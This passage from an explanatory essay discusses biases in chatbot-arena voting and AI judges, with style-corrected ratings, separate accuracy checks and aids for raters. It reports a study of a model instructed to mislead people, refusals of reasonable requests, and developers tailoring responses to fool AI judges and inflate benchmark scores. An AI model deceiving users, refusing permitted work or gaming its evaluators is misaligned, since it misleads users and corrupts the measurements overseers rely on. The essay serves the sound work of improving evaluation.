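$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot (z_a - z_b)\big)$$

where θ is the overall strength of the model that wrote each response and γ is how much voters reward each feature. The leaderboard then ranks models by θ alone. This is cheap, because a computer can count words and headings and nobody has to vote again.

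The correction covers only features that someone has thought to measure. Li and colleagues measured much more than length and formatting, using GPT-4-Turbo to score properties such as friendliness, authority and use of rhetorical devices. They found that for conversational prompts, voters rewarded length more than any other property. Across many kinds of prompt, voters disliked responses that admitted a model's limits. A developer could use such estimates to remove the penalty for admitting limits, but some of those responses were probably refusals of reasonable requests, which voters were right to mark down.

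The same problem affects almost every style term. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an output seemed and its overall quality score. They couldn't tell whether the assertive tone raised the scores or whether good answers also tend to sound assertive. Removing everything that varies with assertiveness would remove real quality along with the bias. A safer way to estimate γ is to show people versions of one answer that differ only in tone, then apply that estimate to ordinary votes.

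Since γ is the same for everyone, this correction doesn't remove personal preferences. Removing them requires adding the resemblance term from earlier, β(*s*ᵢₐ − *s*ᵢᵦ), to the regression, which requires a sample of each voter's prose. The French arena doesn't require accounts and keeps only short-term session identifiers, so it couldn't collect such samples without giving up some of the privacy and convenience that attract its users. It could use the prompts from a single session, but models may already have copied those prompts, and people write differently to chatbots. For a leaderboard with many voters, the personal term may not be worth adding unless some models copy users more than others do.

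### Scoring correctness separately

When raters cast a single vote, they have to weigh accuracy against everything else. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, factual errors counted much less than refusals to answer in overall quality scores. Developers can instead ask raters separately whether a response is correct and which response they like, then give accuracy the weight it deserves.

However, a separate question doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different prompt. The workers marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Once they thought an answer was bad, they apparently expected it to contain errors. A rater who likes an answer because it resembles her own writing could make the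 opposite mistake and not look for errors.

Besides a separate question, raters may need help with checking. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested different kinds of help on problems too hard for the participants to solve. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged eight AI answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry, four of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

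People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones (calculated from the published accuracy). Adding an explanation that argued the answer was right raised these figures to 75% and about 58%. With arguments both for and against the answer, the figures were 68% and about 47%. Showing both sides therefore reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about six points compared with showing answers alone, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

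Participants who read the full reasoning that the AI had written before answering judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw arguments on both sides, but they accepted more of both right and wrong answers. The two-sided arguments therefore look more useful for a developer who mainly wants to catch errors. They also take little effort to produce, since a model can write them.

Raters might learn from feedback which answers not to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered scientific reasoning questions with advice from a model that was either helpful or instructed to mislead them. When people learned the right answers, they came to rely more on the helpful model than on the misleading one. Yet after four consecutive errors, the misleading model still persuaded them 61% of the time. A few corrections are therefore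 unlikely to stop raters from habitually trusting familiar prose, although raters who get feedback for months might do better.

For questions with a checkable answer, the best remedy is probably to use experts or a reliable reference. A rater could see a list of each response's claims, such as "bleach removes limescale", with a source to check them against, instead of the original prose. This removes most of the influence of style, whether personal or shared. It takes more of the rater's time, and it doesn't work for a wedding speech or for advice on which reasonable people differ.

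### Using AI judges

AI judges are cheap, and they may be stricter about errors. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, having fewer severe errors raised a response's chance of winning to 76.2% when GPT-4-Turbo judged and 62.9% when people did. These chances correspond to log-odds leads of 1.16 and 0.53, so an opposing style preference of 0.5 would cancel less than half of the lead with GPT-4-Turbo but nearly all of it with people.

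The comparison favours GPT-4-Turbo, though, because it also identified the errors. If it missed an error or marked a correct claim as an error, it probably made the same misjudgment when voting. Four of the researchers reviewed a sample and agreed with 85.1% of the errors it had found. That is good agreement, but the remaining disagreements could still account for some of its advantage over people.

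An AI judge also has its own preferences, including one for predictable text, and applies them to every pair. The preferences of a hundred raters with different writing styles partly cancel out, but asking the same judge a hundred times mostly repeats the same preferences. Developers can exploit these preferences. Li and colleagues shifted models' scores by up to 0.59 points on a ten-point benchmark and 31.9 points on a hundred-point one by making the models' responses fit a judge's preferences or go against them.

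Using judges from several model families would reduce the advantage that Awuni and colleagues found for responses from a judge's own family, but not the effect of tastes that the families share. Human raters could check a sample of the verdicts, particularly where the judges disagree. They would also need to check some unanimous verdicts, because judges with the same taste in prose may all choose the same wrong answer.
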